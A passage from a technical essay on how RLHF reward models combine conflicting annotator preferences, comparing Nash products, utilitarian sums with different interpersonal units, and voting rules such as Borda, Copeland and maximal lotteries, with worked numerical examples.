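The choice of baseline can change the ranking, though. In the table, each person's baseline is their own worst response. Suppose the baseline is instead a refusal to answer, which both people like less than any of the responses. If the refusal is 1 unit of scaled utility below each person's worst response, Ann's gains are 4, 2 and 1 and Ben's are 1, 2 and 1.5, so A and B tie at 4. If it is 2 units below, A wins by 10 to 9. As both baselines fall together, the product behaves more like the sum, because adding the same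 amount to both people's gains brings the ratio between them closer to 1.

Choices can reveal a person's gain over a refusal, but not their utility level. If annotators compare refusals with answers, a Bradley-Terry model estimates the gap between them for each person, and the unknown noise scale doesn't affect how the products of these gains rank. A developer who accepts the refusal as the baseline can therefore apply the rule without comparing Ann's units with Ben's. The rule still makes an implicit comparison between them, because it assumes that doubling Ann's gain makes up for halving Ben's.

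The product also makes sense only when nobody falls below the baseline. For any given answer, at least one of thousands of annotators will probably prefer a refusal. If the developer excludes every answer that leaves someone worse off than the refusal, each annotator has a veto.

A language model can mix responses, giving A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. If people care about the expected utility of the mixture, and the worst responses are the baselines, the product is (1 + 2p)(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.25, so the model should give A a quarter of the time. Mixing would never raise the sum of utilities above what the best single response gives. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) mainly combines several parties' rewards with the Nash product, because it protects against severe imbalance between them. The paper also covers the average and the minimum, and shows that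 the rewards can be learned at the same statistical rate under all three rules. However, the average and the minimum also require the parties' rewards to be on one scale, so a good estimate of each party's reward is not enough for them.

### A transfer that counts the same for everyone

Caradonna and Raines take a more systematic approach to choosing a unit. They start from a transfer, written φ_t(x), which takes an allocation x and adds t units of some good. The good can be abstract, provided that adding nothing changes nothing and that adding 2 units and then 3 is the same as adding 5. The transfer is a utility unit for a person if

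u_i(φ_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t

for every allocation x and every feasible amount t. The clearest case is a physical good that each person values at a constant rate. If an extra litre of oil always adds 1 to Ann's utility and 1 to Ben's, a gap of 5 on either scale is worth five litres. Such a transfer is the common object that Luce and Raiffa's two people with measuring sticks were missing.

A profile, meaning a list with one utility function for each person, is interpersonally comparable if a single transfer serves as the unit for everyone. Caradonna and Raines think a common unit makes it coherent for a planner to treat everyone's utility differences as lying on one scale, but they don't claim that the resulting numbers measure what people feel. Some groups disagree so much that no transfer benefits everyone, so no choice of utility functions makes their preferences comparable.

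Their main theorem about aggregation concerns a planner who ranks allocations for any comparable profile. The planner has to meet four conditions:

- The ranking uses only comparisons of utility gaps. It stays the same if we multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number or add a separate constant to each person's.
- The ranking of two allocations depends only on people's utilities for those two.
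- If an allocation is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it ranks higher.
- Swapping people's utility functions doesn't change the ranking.

The last three resemble the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem. These three and the first all hold exactly when the planner ranks allocations by the sum of utilities. The proof closely follows one that d'Aspremont and Gevers published in 1977. They assumed unit comparability, whereas Caradonna and Raines derive it from the common transfer. The theorem takes the utility functions as given, so it doesn't determine which transfer to use if a group's preferences allow more than one.

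For people who maximise expected utility over lotteries, the possible transfers lead to only a few rules. Caradonna and Raines assume that the prizes are amounts of money and that everyone prefers more. One kind of transfer moves probability from some prizes to others. If everyone likes the move, each person's weight in the sum of utilities is 1 divided by their utility gain from it, which is a possible source of Harsanyi's weights. Moving probability from the smallest prize to the largest produces relative utilitarianism. Another kind of transfer reduces the chance of the smallest prize and scales up the other probabilities in proportion. Everyone's comparable utility is then the logarithm of their expected utility gain over the smallest prize, and adding these logarithms ranks lotteries as the Nash product does.

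Caradonna and Raines prove that, when the group is large and varied enough, these two kinds of transfer and their combinations are the only ones. Some combinations amount to a Nash product with a baseline below the smallest prize.

This also partly answers an old criticism of Harsanyi. John Weymark, John Roemer and others objected that people's rankings of lotteries don't determine that expected utilities are the numbers to add, since their squares or logarithms could represent the same rankings. On Caradonna and Raines's account, suitably weighted expected utilities and their logarithms can be added, but most other transformations can't, because no common transfer would fit them.

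### Responses as lotteries

Caradonna and Raines assume a smooth, continuous space of allocations with at least two dimensions, so that a planner can always change an allocation slightly. Their theorems don't apply to a choice between finished responses, because a list of texts is not such a space. For example, there is no general way to add a hundredth of a unit of anything to a recipe, let alone a unit that every reader values equally.

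They could apply to a language model's probabilities of giving those responses. Suppose the model sometimes gives C, and we shift one percentage point of probability from C to B. Ann gains 0.01 and Ben gains 0.005. If we double Ben's utilities, their gains are equal and the shift can serve as a common unit. The totals for A and B are then both 3.

Other shifts also benefit both people but produce different rankings. If we move probability from C to a mixture of 90% B and 10% A, Ann gains three times as much as Ben. Ben's utilities therefore get three times the weight of Ann's, as under relative utilitarianism, and B wins. If we move probability to B from a mixture of 80% C and 20% A, Ben gains one and a half times as much as Ann, and A wins easily. Each shift provides a legitimate unit in Caradonna and Raines's sense.

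Adding one more person can leave no unit. Suppose Cara's scaled utilities are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2.5 for C. The three people's utilities then add up to 3 for every response, so any shift in probability that raises one person's expected utility lowers somebody else's. The same problem arises whenever there are only two responses and people disagree about which is better, as in the original example, where shifting probability towards A hurts Ben and shifting it towards B hurts Ann.

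Annotators seldom choose between lotteries. Unlike people choosing between money prizes, they also don't agree on both the best and the worst option. Everyone might rank gibberish last, which would provide a common baseline for the Nash product, but no response is likely to be everyone's favourite.

### Asking annotators how much they would pay

Another option is to collect the unit along with the labels. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum had five annotators make more than 25,000 judgments on pairs of responses. The annotators marked the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. The payments were hypothetical, and some judgments used a reference improvement worth 1 instead of money. Annotators reported that stating an amount made each judgment take about 6% to 10% longer.

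Whitfill and Slocum use these amounts to decide between prompts. Suppose one chatbot corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another improves the spelling on a different prompt. Two people could agree about which response is better on each prompt, and so give identical labels, but prefer different chatbots because they disagree about which improvement matters more. From this, Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that sees only such labels can always find the preferred chatbot. The theorem assumes every label exactly matches the person's ranking, so it doesn't cover evidence from how often people contradict themselves. Whitfill and Slocum reject that evidence separately, partly because people would choose correct spelling about as reliably as safe medical advice.

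A second theorem shows that willingness to pay solves the problem if the data cover every possible pair of responses and utility is quasi-linear in money. Quasi-linear utility means that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person, however much money they have. Under these conditions, a developer can fit the rewards to the stated amounts and maximise the average reward to obtain the preferred chatbot.

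The experiments give the idea some support. In one, annotators compared two chatbots that differed on only three prompts, so it was practical to ask which they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts favoured the annotator's preferred chatbot in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary labels. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred chatbot in 92% of these.

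In a more realistic training run, both methods matched the annotators' preferred response about equally often (51.6% against 51.1%). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by how much the annotator would pay, the stated amounts did better than ordinary labels (56.7% against 52.8%), so they seem to contain information about which prompts matter more. Ordinary labels did better on matters of style.

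None of this compares one person with another. Whitfill and Slocum set that problem aside by taking the developer's own preference as the target. They suggest dividing each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation, since multiplying a reward function by a constant doesn't change which chatbot it favours. That is true for one person, but using a different constant for each person changes how much each counts relative to the others. If Ann's amounts have a standard deviation of $4 and Ben's have one of $1, her $4 counts the same as his $1. The unit shared between people is then one standard deviation, and the dollars only help to measure gaps within each person's scale.

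Adding up raw dollars has a different problem, because a dollar is worth less to a rich person. Suppose Ann earns $200,000 a year and would pay $10 for A instead of B, while Ben earns $20,000 and would pay $4 for B instead of A. The dollar total favours A. If utility rises with the logarithm of income, a small payment reduces each person's utility in proportion to the share of income it takes. Ann's $10 is 0.005% of her income and Ben's $4 is 0.02% of his, so Ben has four times as much utility at stake. Quasi-linearity doesn't solve this, because a dollar could have a constant value for each person and still be worth more to Ben than to Ann.

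Caradonna and Raines show that measuring utility in money can reverse a policy choice. In their example, a planner chooses between two price changes that raise the same revenue and affect three households, with incomes of 1, 1 and 2. When the planner measures each household's loss in money at a fixed set of reference prices, the household with the highest income gets about three times the weight of one of the others, and the planner chooses the second price change. When the planner instead uses a common unit based on scaling every household's purchases up by the same proportion, the planner chooses the first. Caradonna and Raines also prove that the money measures in this example have no common unit, even though they use the same prices for everyone. But the proportional unit also depends on a judgment that an extra 1% of consumption is worth the same to rich and poor.

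### Units that enter as assumptions

Work on reward models often assumes a common unit in the set-up, without defending it as a comparison between people. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how far training methods can fall short of the highest possible average utility. They give every user utilities between 0 and 1 and the same temperature parameter β, so everyone's noise scale is 1/β. They note that this bound is a weaker assumption than the usual one of equal ranges, since a user's utilities don't have to span the whole interval.

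The unit therefore comes from the shared β. If β is 5, Ann's utilities for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 0.2 and 0.1. A then has a higher average utility than B, 0.3 compared with 0.2. If Ben's β were 1 instead, the same choices would give him utilities of 0, 1 and 0.5. These also lie between 0 and 1, but B would now have the higher average, 0.6 compared with 0.3. Sharing β is a reasonable simplification for proving that a method can fail, because equal noise is one of the cases that can occur when noise is allowed to vary. But a guarantee that a method does well under a shared β may not hold if people's noise differs.

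Training algorithms can also impose a unit. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out that rewards for different prompts are not guaranteed to share a scale. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, doesn't need a shared scale, because it standardises the rewards of the responses it samples for each prompt. This is equal variance applied to prompts. If a developer trained a reward model on willingness to pay and then used GRPO, the standardisation would discard much of the information about which prompts matter more. Where different people ask different questions, someone choosing between recipes would count about as much as someone asking about kidney disease.

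### Comparing levels in MaxMin-RLHF

Methods that help the worst-off group have to compare utility levels, which requires more than a shared unit. The best-known is *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which *MPO* (2025) describes as one of two commonly used approaches to diverse preferences.

MaxMin-RLHF first sorts annotators into groups and trains a reward model for each. It assigns every annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its members' choices, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model. At each step, it calculates the language model's expected reward for each group, selects the group with the lowest, and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward, subject to the usual drift penalty.

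Chakraborty and colleagues describe no step that normalises the groups' rewards before the algorithm compares them. Each group's reward model comes from ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which leaves the level of its rewards arbitrary, so in practice the level depends on accidents such as how the network was initialised. If Ann and Ben belong to different groups, and the reward model for Ben's group scores everything much higher, the algorithm will select Ann's group at every step and ignore Ben's.

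The method still did well in the experiments. In one, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate two groups of users, one wanting answers that a primary-school child could follow and the other wanting answers that only a doctoral student could. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The MaxMin model won 57.5% of the time by the first group's standard and 60% by the second's. A model trained on a single reward, with ten users from the first group for every one from the second, won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time.

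These results show that the method can serve both groups better than pooling does when one group is much smaller. They don't show whether the comparison of reward levels between the groups was meaningful. GPT-4 simulated both groups, so their choices were probably similarly noisy, and the win rates used to measure success don't depend on the level of the rewards.

A developer could remove the arbitrary levels by subtracting the starting model's expected reward for each group. The algorithm would then compare gains over the starting model, but choices identify each group's gains only in units of that group's noise. Suppose a change in the model gives Ann's and Ben's groups equal gains of 2 in some true common unit, and the noise scale is 1 for Ann's group and 2 for Ben's. The measured gains are 2 and 1, so the algorithm treats Ben's group as worse off and gives it priority. In a sum of scaled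 utilities, the same noise would reduce the influence of Ben's group.

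## The view that comparisons are votes and need no unit

An election produces a winner without anyone measuring how much each voter gains. Some researchers see reward modelling the same way. They treat each label as a vote and the pooled reward as the result of a voting rule, and they think a developer should judge the rule by its properties. One such property is that a response wins if most people prefer it to each of the others. On this view, the developer needs no exchange rate between Ann's utility and Ben's, because the scores aren't meant to measure anybody's welfare.

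The idea comes from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. According to *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024), researchers in that field judge a voting rule either by whether it satisfies axioms, meaning stated requirements, or by how much utility it can lose in the worst case. People who think comparisons need no unit rely on axioms, because measuring lost utility requires a unit.

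Dai and Fleisig also note limits to the analogy with elections. Voters usually choose from a fixed list of candidates and can rank all of them. Annotators may not represent the people who will use the chatbot, each of them sees only a few responses, and the reward model has to score responses that nobody has seen. Training therefore has to generalise from the labels as well as combine conflicting ones, and Dai and Fleisig think RLHF research has focused almost entirely on generalising.

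### Votes without names

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) made the link between reward models and voting widely known. It defines hidden context as anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the annotator is, which instructions she followed and whether her attention slipped. A passing error by Ann and a lasting disagreement from Ben are both hidden context, and the reward model averages over them in the same way.

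In experiments by Siththaranjan and colleagues, pooling labels made under two sets of instructions settled how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, although no annotator had been asked about that. They used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators labelled half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model is trained on these labels without information about which instructions each one followed. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for a model trained on both.

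### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

In an idealised case, the pooled reward follows the Borda count exactly. Suppose the developer has unlimited labels for one prompt, draws both responses in each pair at random from the same distribution, and lets every response have its own score. Write P(y over z) for the share of labels that favour response y when it is compared with response z. The Borda score of y is the average of P(y over z) over randomly drawn responses z, where y counts as tying with itself.

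The proof, which Halpern and colleagues give in their survey, starts from the usual training penalty. Averaged over random pairs, the penalty is

L(r) = average over y and z of −P(y over z) · ln logistic(r(y) − r(z)).

If we raise r(y) slightly, each rival z changes the penalty in proportion to

logistic(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z).

This is the predicted probability that y beats z minus the actual share of labels in which it does. At the best-fitting scores, a slight change in r(y) can't reduce the penalty, so these differences must average to zero. Therefore

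Borda(y) = average over z of logistic(r(y) − r(z)).

Let f(t) be the average over z of logistic(t − r(z)). This function is the same for every response and always increases with t. The previous equation is then Borda(y) = f(r(y)), so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The proof requires that finite best-fitting scores exist, which Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee by adding a small penalty for large scores. It doesn't require any annotator to follow the Bradley-Terry model. The labels could vary because annotators make errors, because they disagree with each other, or both. In a real reward model, the scores of different responses depend on shared parameters, so the ranking can differ from the Borda count and even contradict a unanimous preference.

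The result is much older than reward models. Halpern and colleagues find the key equation in Zermelo's 1929 paper. Bradley and Terry, and later Lester Ford, rediscovered it, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech restated it. All of them assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the outcomes. Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues published a version close to the one above in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought it to reward modelling.

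*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the Borda count in which five people rank three colours. Three rank blue first, red second and green third, and the other two rank red first, green second and blue third. A colour gets one point from each person for every colour that person ranks below it. Red wins with 7 points, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2, although three of the five people rank blue first.

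If we fit Bradley-Terry scores to these preferences, with each pair equally common, we get 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The fitted model predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time and green 82% of the time, but the true figures are 40% and 100%. The two errors cancel because red's predicted and actual win rates both add up to 140%.

Critics of the Borda count say it favours bland responses, which few people dislike, over distinctive ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example that fits this complaint. One response has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. A second has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and a third has a utility of 2 for everyone. The first has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. The second still gets the highest Borda score, 0.60 against 0.57 for the first, because 90% of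 people prefer it to the third.

### Taking the majority's label first

A developer can change the voting rule by changing the labels before training. Many projects collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. P(y over z) is then 1 if y won the majority and 0 if it lost. The Borda theorem still applies, but each response's average now depends only on how many rivals it beats by majority. Ranking options by this number is called the Copeland rule.

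Blue wins under this rule because it beats both red and green by three to two. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that this holds in general when everyone ranks all the responses. If some response beats every other by a majority, which makes it a Condorcet winner, training on majority labels gives it the highest score. (As with an annotator who always makes the same choice, no finite score fits such a response best.)

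Xiao and colleagues use the same result to explain why ordinary RLHF works well. Developers usually pay for one label per pair of responses, which also makes every P(y over z) either 0 or 1. If every pair has exactly one label, ordinary training follows the Copeland rule and gives the highest score to any response that wins all its comparisons. But each "majority" is then one person, possibly a different person for each pair, so most annotators may dislike a response that wins every comparison. Xiao and colleagues call the property largely incidental, because it comes from saving money on labels.

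Majority labels also discard the size of each majority. A response that wins 51% of the labels for a pair is recorded the same way as one that wins 99%. If the developer pools equal numbers of labels from Ann and Ben, taking the majority removes Ben's preference for B from the data.

### Majorities that form a cycle

Sometimes no response beats all the others. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob's order is green, red, blue, and Carla's is blue, green, red. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red.

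The Borda and Copeland rules both give a three-way tie here. A language model trained on real labels won't preserve the tie, because random variation in the data or training will leave one colour slightly ahead, and optimisation will then increase that colour's share. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries instead, a rule that assigns a probability to each response rather than selecting a single one. Germain Kreweras introduced the rule in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn later developed it.

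To define it, let the margin M(y, z) be P(y over z) − P(z over y). A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p such that, for any other set q,

average of M(y, z) ≥ 0, with y drawn from p and z drawn from q.

This means that if we draw one response from p and one from q, people prefer the one from p at least as often as the one from q. An unbeatable strategy is defined the same way in a two-player game where each player names a response and the margin sets the payoff.

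With Ana, Bob and Carla, the game has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors, and the maximal lottery gives each colour a third of the probability. An opponent who always names red, for example, beats blue by a margin of 1/3, loses to green by 1/3 and ties with red, so the average margin is zero. If we gave red half the probability and the other two a quarter each, an opponent who always named green would win by an average margin of 1/12.

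The three rules can differ even when there is a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank red first, then blue, then green; 20% rank blue, green, red; and 40% rank green, red, blue. Red beats blue with 80% of the votes, while blue beats green and green beats red with 60% each.

| Rule | Five people, no cycle | Ana, Bob and Carla | 40%, 20% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, from pooling all the labels | Red | Tie | Red |
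| Copeland, from majority labels | Blue | Tie | Tie |
| Maximal lottery | Blue | A third each | Green 60%, red 20%, blue 20% |

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a language model towards such a lottery. It uses a model of P(y over z) directly and never converts the comparisons into one score per response. The language model plays against other versions of itself and is rewarded when people would prefer its response. The target is the policy π (the language model's probabilities for its responses) that solves

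maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′),

where π′ is the opponent's policy. For one prompt with a finite list of responses and no drift penalty, the solution is the maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also show that annotators with no preference do no harm if they choose at random, because they add equally to both sides of each margin.

They tested the idea on a small Google language model, Gemma 2 2B, which had to name a favourite colour. Each training set contained 2,048 simulated comparisons. With the preferences of the five people, the model answered red nearly every time after ordinary RLHF, and blue after training with a method from the Nash learning family. With the cycle, ordinary RLHF settled on green, while the Nash method produced each colour about 33% of the time. The experiment confirms that the mathematics carries over to a trained model. However, the simulated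 annotators made no errors and there were only three possible answers, so it provides little evidence about how the method would do with essays or medical advice.

### The case for one label, one vote

Counting votes is attractive mainly because it requires less information from the data. Whether Ben's 70% reflects a mild preference, fatigue or a difficult comparison, his label still records which response he picked. A developer who treats the label only as a vote doesn't have to defend converting percentages to welfare. Each label also counts the same, so annotators get no extra votes for claiming to care more or for noticing finer differences between responses.

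Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons cannot in general identify the response with the highest average utility. Suppose half of a population gains 3 from switching to response B and the other half loses 1. In a second population, half gain 1 and the other half lose 3. If everyone picks the response they prefer, both populations split their labels evenly, although switching raises average utility in the first and lowers it in the second. Unlimited labels wouldn't help an algorithm tell the two apart. Halpern and colleagues reach the same conclusion for pooled labels from people who choose with Bradley-Terry noise. Someone who thinks of the reward as a vote count can accept these results, because a tied vote correctly describes both populations.

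Voting rules also have faults that researchers can prove and sometimes fix. For example, the Borda count is sensitive to near-duplicate responses, and language models produce many of these. Suppose 60% of people prefer B to A, 80% prefer A to C, and 70% prefer B to C. B has the highest Borda score. If the developer samples three paraphrases of C instead of one, A overtakes B, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. This happens because more people prefer A to C than prefer B to C, and comparisons with C now count three times.

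Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proved that ordinary Bradley-Terry training has this fault and proposed a repair, which Halpern and colleagues describe. The repair weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Three paraphrases of C then share roughly the weight that one would have had, and B stays ahead. The repair depends on a chosen measure of similarity, so the developer has to decide when two responses count as the same answer. Maximal lotteries ignore exact duplicates without any such repair, but near-duplicates can still change them.

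Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect hidden context that the developer has not recorded. Their reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score, and the range is wide where labels conflict. When they ranked responses by the low end of the range, one version of the model preferred the harmful answer on 13.4% of the trick prompts, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Ranking by the low end gives more influence to people who object to a response, which is reasonable for harmful answers but would need a separate justification in disputes about taste.

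### Who loses under a voting rule

A developer who counts votes still decides whose loss is acceptable. With two responses and a 60–40 split, the Borda count, the Copeland rule and the maximal lottery all choose the majority's response, so the 40% never get the one they prefer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should instead give the two responses 60% and 40% of the time. They prove that probabilities matching every pairwise split exist exactly when the pooled choices fit a Bradley-Terry model, so none exist for Ana, Bob and Carla. Even where they exist, a developer must choose between always giving the majority's response and giving each response in proportion to its support, and a more accurate vote count doesn't settle that choice.

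The Borda count has its own unit, which is one place in a person's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if annotators don't err, a response's Borda score is its average percentile across people's rankings. The rule therefore adds up places, and moving up one place counts the same for everybody. In the example with five people, switching from red to blue moves three people up one place and two people down two places, so the losses outnumber the gains by four to three. Red wins because two people put green between red and blue, and the rule counts their preference for red as stronger for that reason. The Copeland rule and maximal lotteries don't do this, since they compare two responses by counting the people who prefer each one.

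Counting each label as one vote also gives noisier annotators' preferences less influence, because they sometimes vote against the response they prefer. Suppose Ann picks A 95% of the time, while Ben and Cara each pick B 70% of the time. Two of the three prefer B, but if each labels the pair once, B wins the majority only 51% of the time. If the developer collects many labels from each and pools them, A wins with 51.7% of the total. The developer could avoid this by having everyone label the pair several times and counting only each person's usual answer.

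This is one reason why counting each label as one vote doesn't give each person one vote. Another is that someone who labels more pairs casts more votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a rule can work from the pooled percentages alone only if its result doesn't depend on which person made which comparison. For example, suppose Ann ranks A above B above C, and Ben ranks C above B above A. B is the second choice of both, so it seems a natural compromise. If Ann instead ranks B above A above C, and Ben ranks C above A above B, the compromise is A. Every pair is tied at one vote each in both cases, so no rule that uses only the percentages can choose B in the first case and A in the second.

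Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a case in which a majority with a mild preference outvotes a minority with much more at stake. A company trains a chatbot to advise American students on applying to college and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for most students but may prevent some others from working out how to afford college.

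The outcome of this vote depends on how reliably the majority chooses. Suppose 20% of the customers have low incomes and pick the grant information 99% of the time. If the other 80% care so little that they pick other content only 60% of the time, the grant information gets 51.8% of the labels and wins. If they pick other content 65% of the time, it gets 47.8% and loses. Noise can therefore let a strongly motivated minority win, but developers can't rely on it to protect that minority if their reason for counting votes is that noise is a poor measure of stakes.

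### The reply about stakes

Defenders of voting can reply that the labels give no meaning to "much at stake". Saying that the low-income students gain more than the others lose requires a common unit, and choice noise, equal ranges and money each provide one only with an added assumption. If none of these units is defensible, voting can't be faulted for missing the minority's larger stake, because nobody has shown how to measure it from labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer should not always favour a group that feels very strongly about what a chatbot tells everybody else.

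The reply works against someone who claims to find the stakes in the labels, but less well against someone who learned about them elsewhere. The Pell Grant example is persuasive because we know what college costs and what a low income is, and few people would need an exact exchange rate to conclude that losing the chance of college is worse than reading an unwanted paragraph. A developer who agrees could count each low-income student's label five times. In a group of 100 customers who all vote as they prefer, the 20 low-income students would then win by 100 votes to 80. The labels justify neither this weight nor a weight of one.

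## How noise, consistency and number of comparisons weight annotators in a pooled reward

Developers end up weighting annotators unequally even if they never assign anyone a weight. In an ordinary pooled reward, a person's influence depends on how many labels they supply and how reliably they choose. It also depends on whether developers remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers, and whether they preserve disagreement or average it out. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), technical reports often give only partial or implicit reasons for such decisions, or none at all.

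### Three ways to combine the same labels

Suppose a question has two responses, A and B, and annotator i labels the pair n_i times, picking A with probability p_i. If the developer pools everyone's labels, A's expected share is Σ_i n_i · p_i / Σ_i n_i. The fitted score is higher for A when this share is above a half, which is the same as

Σ_i n_i · (p_i − 1/2) > 0.

Annotator i therefore contributes n_i · (p_i − 1/2), which is positive for someone who prefers A and negative for someone who prefers B.

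The developer could instead fit a Bradley-Terry model to each annotator separately and add up their gaps in scaled utility. Annotator i then contributes ln(p_i / (1 − p_i)). Extra labels make this estimate more precise but don't give the annotator more influence. The developer could also give each annotator one vote, worth +1 if they usually pick A and −1 if they usually pick B.

| Probability of choosing A | Pooled fit, per label | Separate fits, summed | One vote per person |
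|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 2.94 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.60 | 1 |

In a pooled fit, an annotator who picks A 99% of the time has about ten times as much influence per label as one who picks A 55% of the time. In a sum of separate fits, the ratio is 23. The two methods differ most in how they treat very consistent annotators. An annotator who picks A 99% of the time instead of 95% has 9% more influence in a pooled fit and 56% more in a sum of separate fits.

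If Ann and Ben label the pair equally often, Ann contributes 0.45 per label towards A and Ben contributes 0.20 towards B, so A wins with 62.5% of the labels. Once Ben supplies more than 2.25 (0.45 / 0.20) times as many labels as Ann, B wins, although neither has changed their mind. With separate fits, A wins by 2.10 however many labels each supplies, and with one vote each, A and B tie.

As more people like Ben join, each labelling as often as Ann, the methods stop favouring A at different points. With two such people, as with Ben and Cara earlier, A loses the majority vote but still wins the pooled fit and the summed log-odds. With three, A gets only 46% of the pooled labels and loses the pooled fit, but the summed log-odds still favour it by 0.40. With four, A loses under every method.

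### Why pooling falls between a vote and a sum

Let d_i be annotator i's gap in scaled utility. In a pooled fit, the influence of each label is logistic(d_i) − 1/2, which is close to d_i / 4 when the gap is small and never exceeds 1/2. Someone who picks A 55% of the time has a gap of 0.20 and an influence of 0.05, a quarter of the gap, as in the table. For someone who picks A 99% of the time, a quarter of the gap is 1.15, but their influence is only 0.49. Pooling therefore roughly adds up scaled utilities when preferences are weak and roughly counts votes when they are strong.

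Pooling gives noisy annotators less weight than steady ones, but it also gives steady annotators less weight than a sum of scaled utilities would. Each of Ben's labels contributes less than half as much as each of Ann's. Ann has 2.25 times Ben's influence in a pooled fit but would have 3.5 times in a sum. Each unit of Ann's scaled utility adds 0.15 to the pooled total, and each unit of Ben's adds 0.24.

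Whether pooling gives Ann too much or too little influence depends on what her steadiness measures. Someone who accepts Edgeworth's unit should think she gets too little, while someone who thinks Ben is noisy because he is tired should worry that Ben does. Suppose two people each gain 2 units from A in a true common unit, but one has a noise scale of 1 and the other a noise scale of 4. They pick A 88% and 62% of the time, so their labels contribute 0.38 and 0.12. The noisier person gains just as much but has about a third of the other's influence. A sum of scaled utilities would reduce this to a quarter. One vote each would make them equal, if the developer had enough labels to tell which response each person usually picks.

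### Pooling across many prompts

A reward model scores responses to many prompts at once, so labels on one pair affect the scores of others. *The Sign Estimator*, by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias, analyzes pooling in a simplified version of this setting. Each response has a list of features, such as how detailed or friendly it is, and a user's utility is a weighted sum of these features. The user's weights form a vector whose direction represents what the user cares about and whose length represents how decisively they choose. Everyone in this setting has the same noise scale, so averaging utilities is equivalent to averaging scaled utilities.

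Write β for a user's vector and X for the difference in features between two responses. If X follows a normal distribution across comparisons, the pooled reward points in the direction of

average over users of w(β) · β, where w(β) = average over comparisons of p · (1 − p),

and p is the user's probability of picking the first response. The quantity p · (1 − p) is 0.25 for someone who flips a coin, 0.21 for someone who picks one response 70% of the time, and 0.05 for someone who picks it 95% of the time. Compared with a simple average of everyone's vectors, pooling therefore gives decisive users lower weights.

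The October 2025 version of the paper goes further. It states that w(β) · β tends to zero as a user becomes more decisive, so that pooling ignores the people who care most. This limit is wrong. An identity called Stein's lemma, which Aouad and colleagues use in their own appendix, gives the following for independent standard normal features:

w(β) · β = average over comparisons of logistic(X · β) · X.

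As β gets longer, logistic(X · β) approaches 1 in comparisons where the user prefers the first response and 0 in the others. The right-hand side then approaches a vector in the same direction as β, with length 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. For users whose vectors have length 1, 5 and 20, the weight falls from 0.21 to 0.08 to 0.02, but the length of the weighted vector rises from 0.21 to 0.38 to 0.40. So the weight tends to zero, but the user's influence on the pooled reward keeps rising towards a limit, as p − 1/2 does for a single pair.

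The ceiling also explains an example in the paper. Suppose 70% of users gain 1 from a response and 30% lose M. The minority can contribute at most 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 against the response, while the majority contributes 0.7 × 0.231 = 0.162 in its favour. Pooling therefore picks the response even if M is 10 and switching to it lowers average utility by 2.3. If the majority gained 0.9 instead of 1, however, it would contribute only 0.148, and a large enough M would lead pooling to reject the response.

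### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose changing the training penalty, which ordinarily grows with how strongly the scores contradict a label. Their sign estimator's penalty is the number of labels the scores contradict, so training aims to give the higher score in each pair to the response chosen more often.

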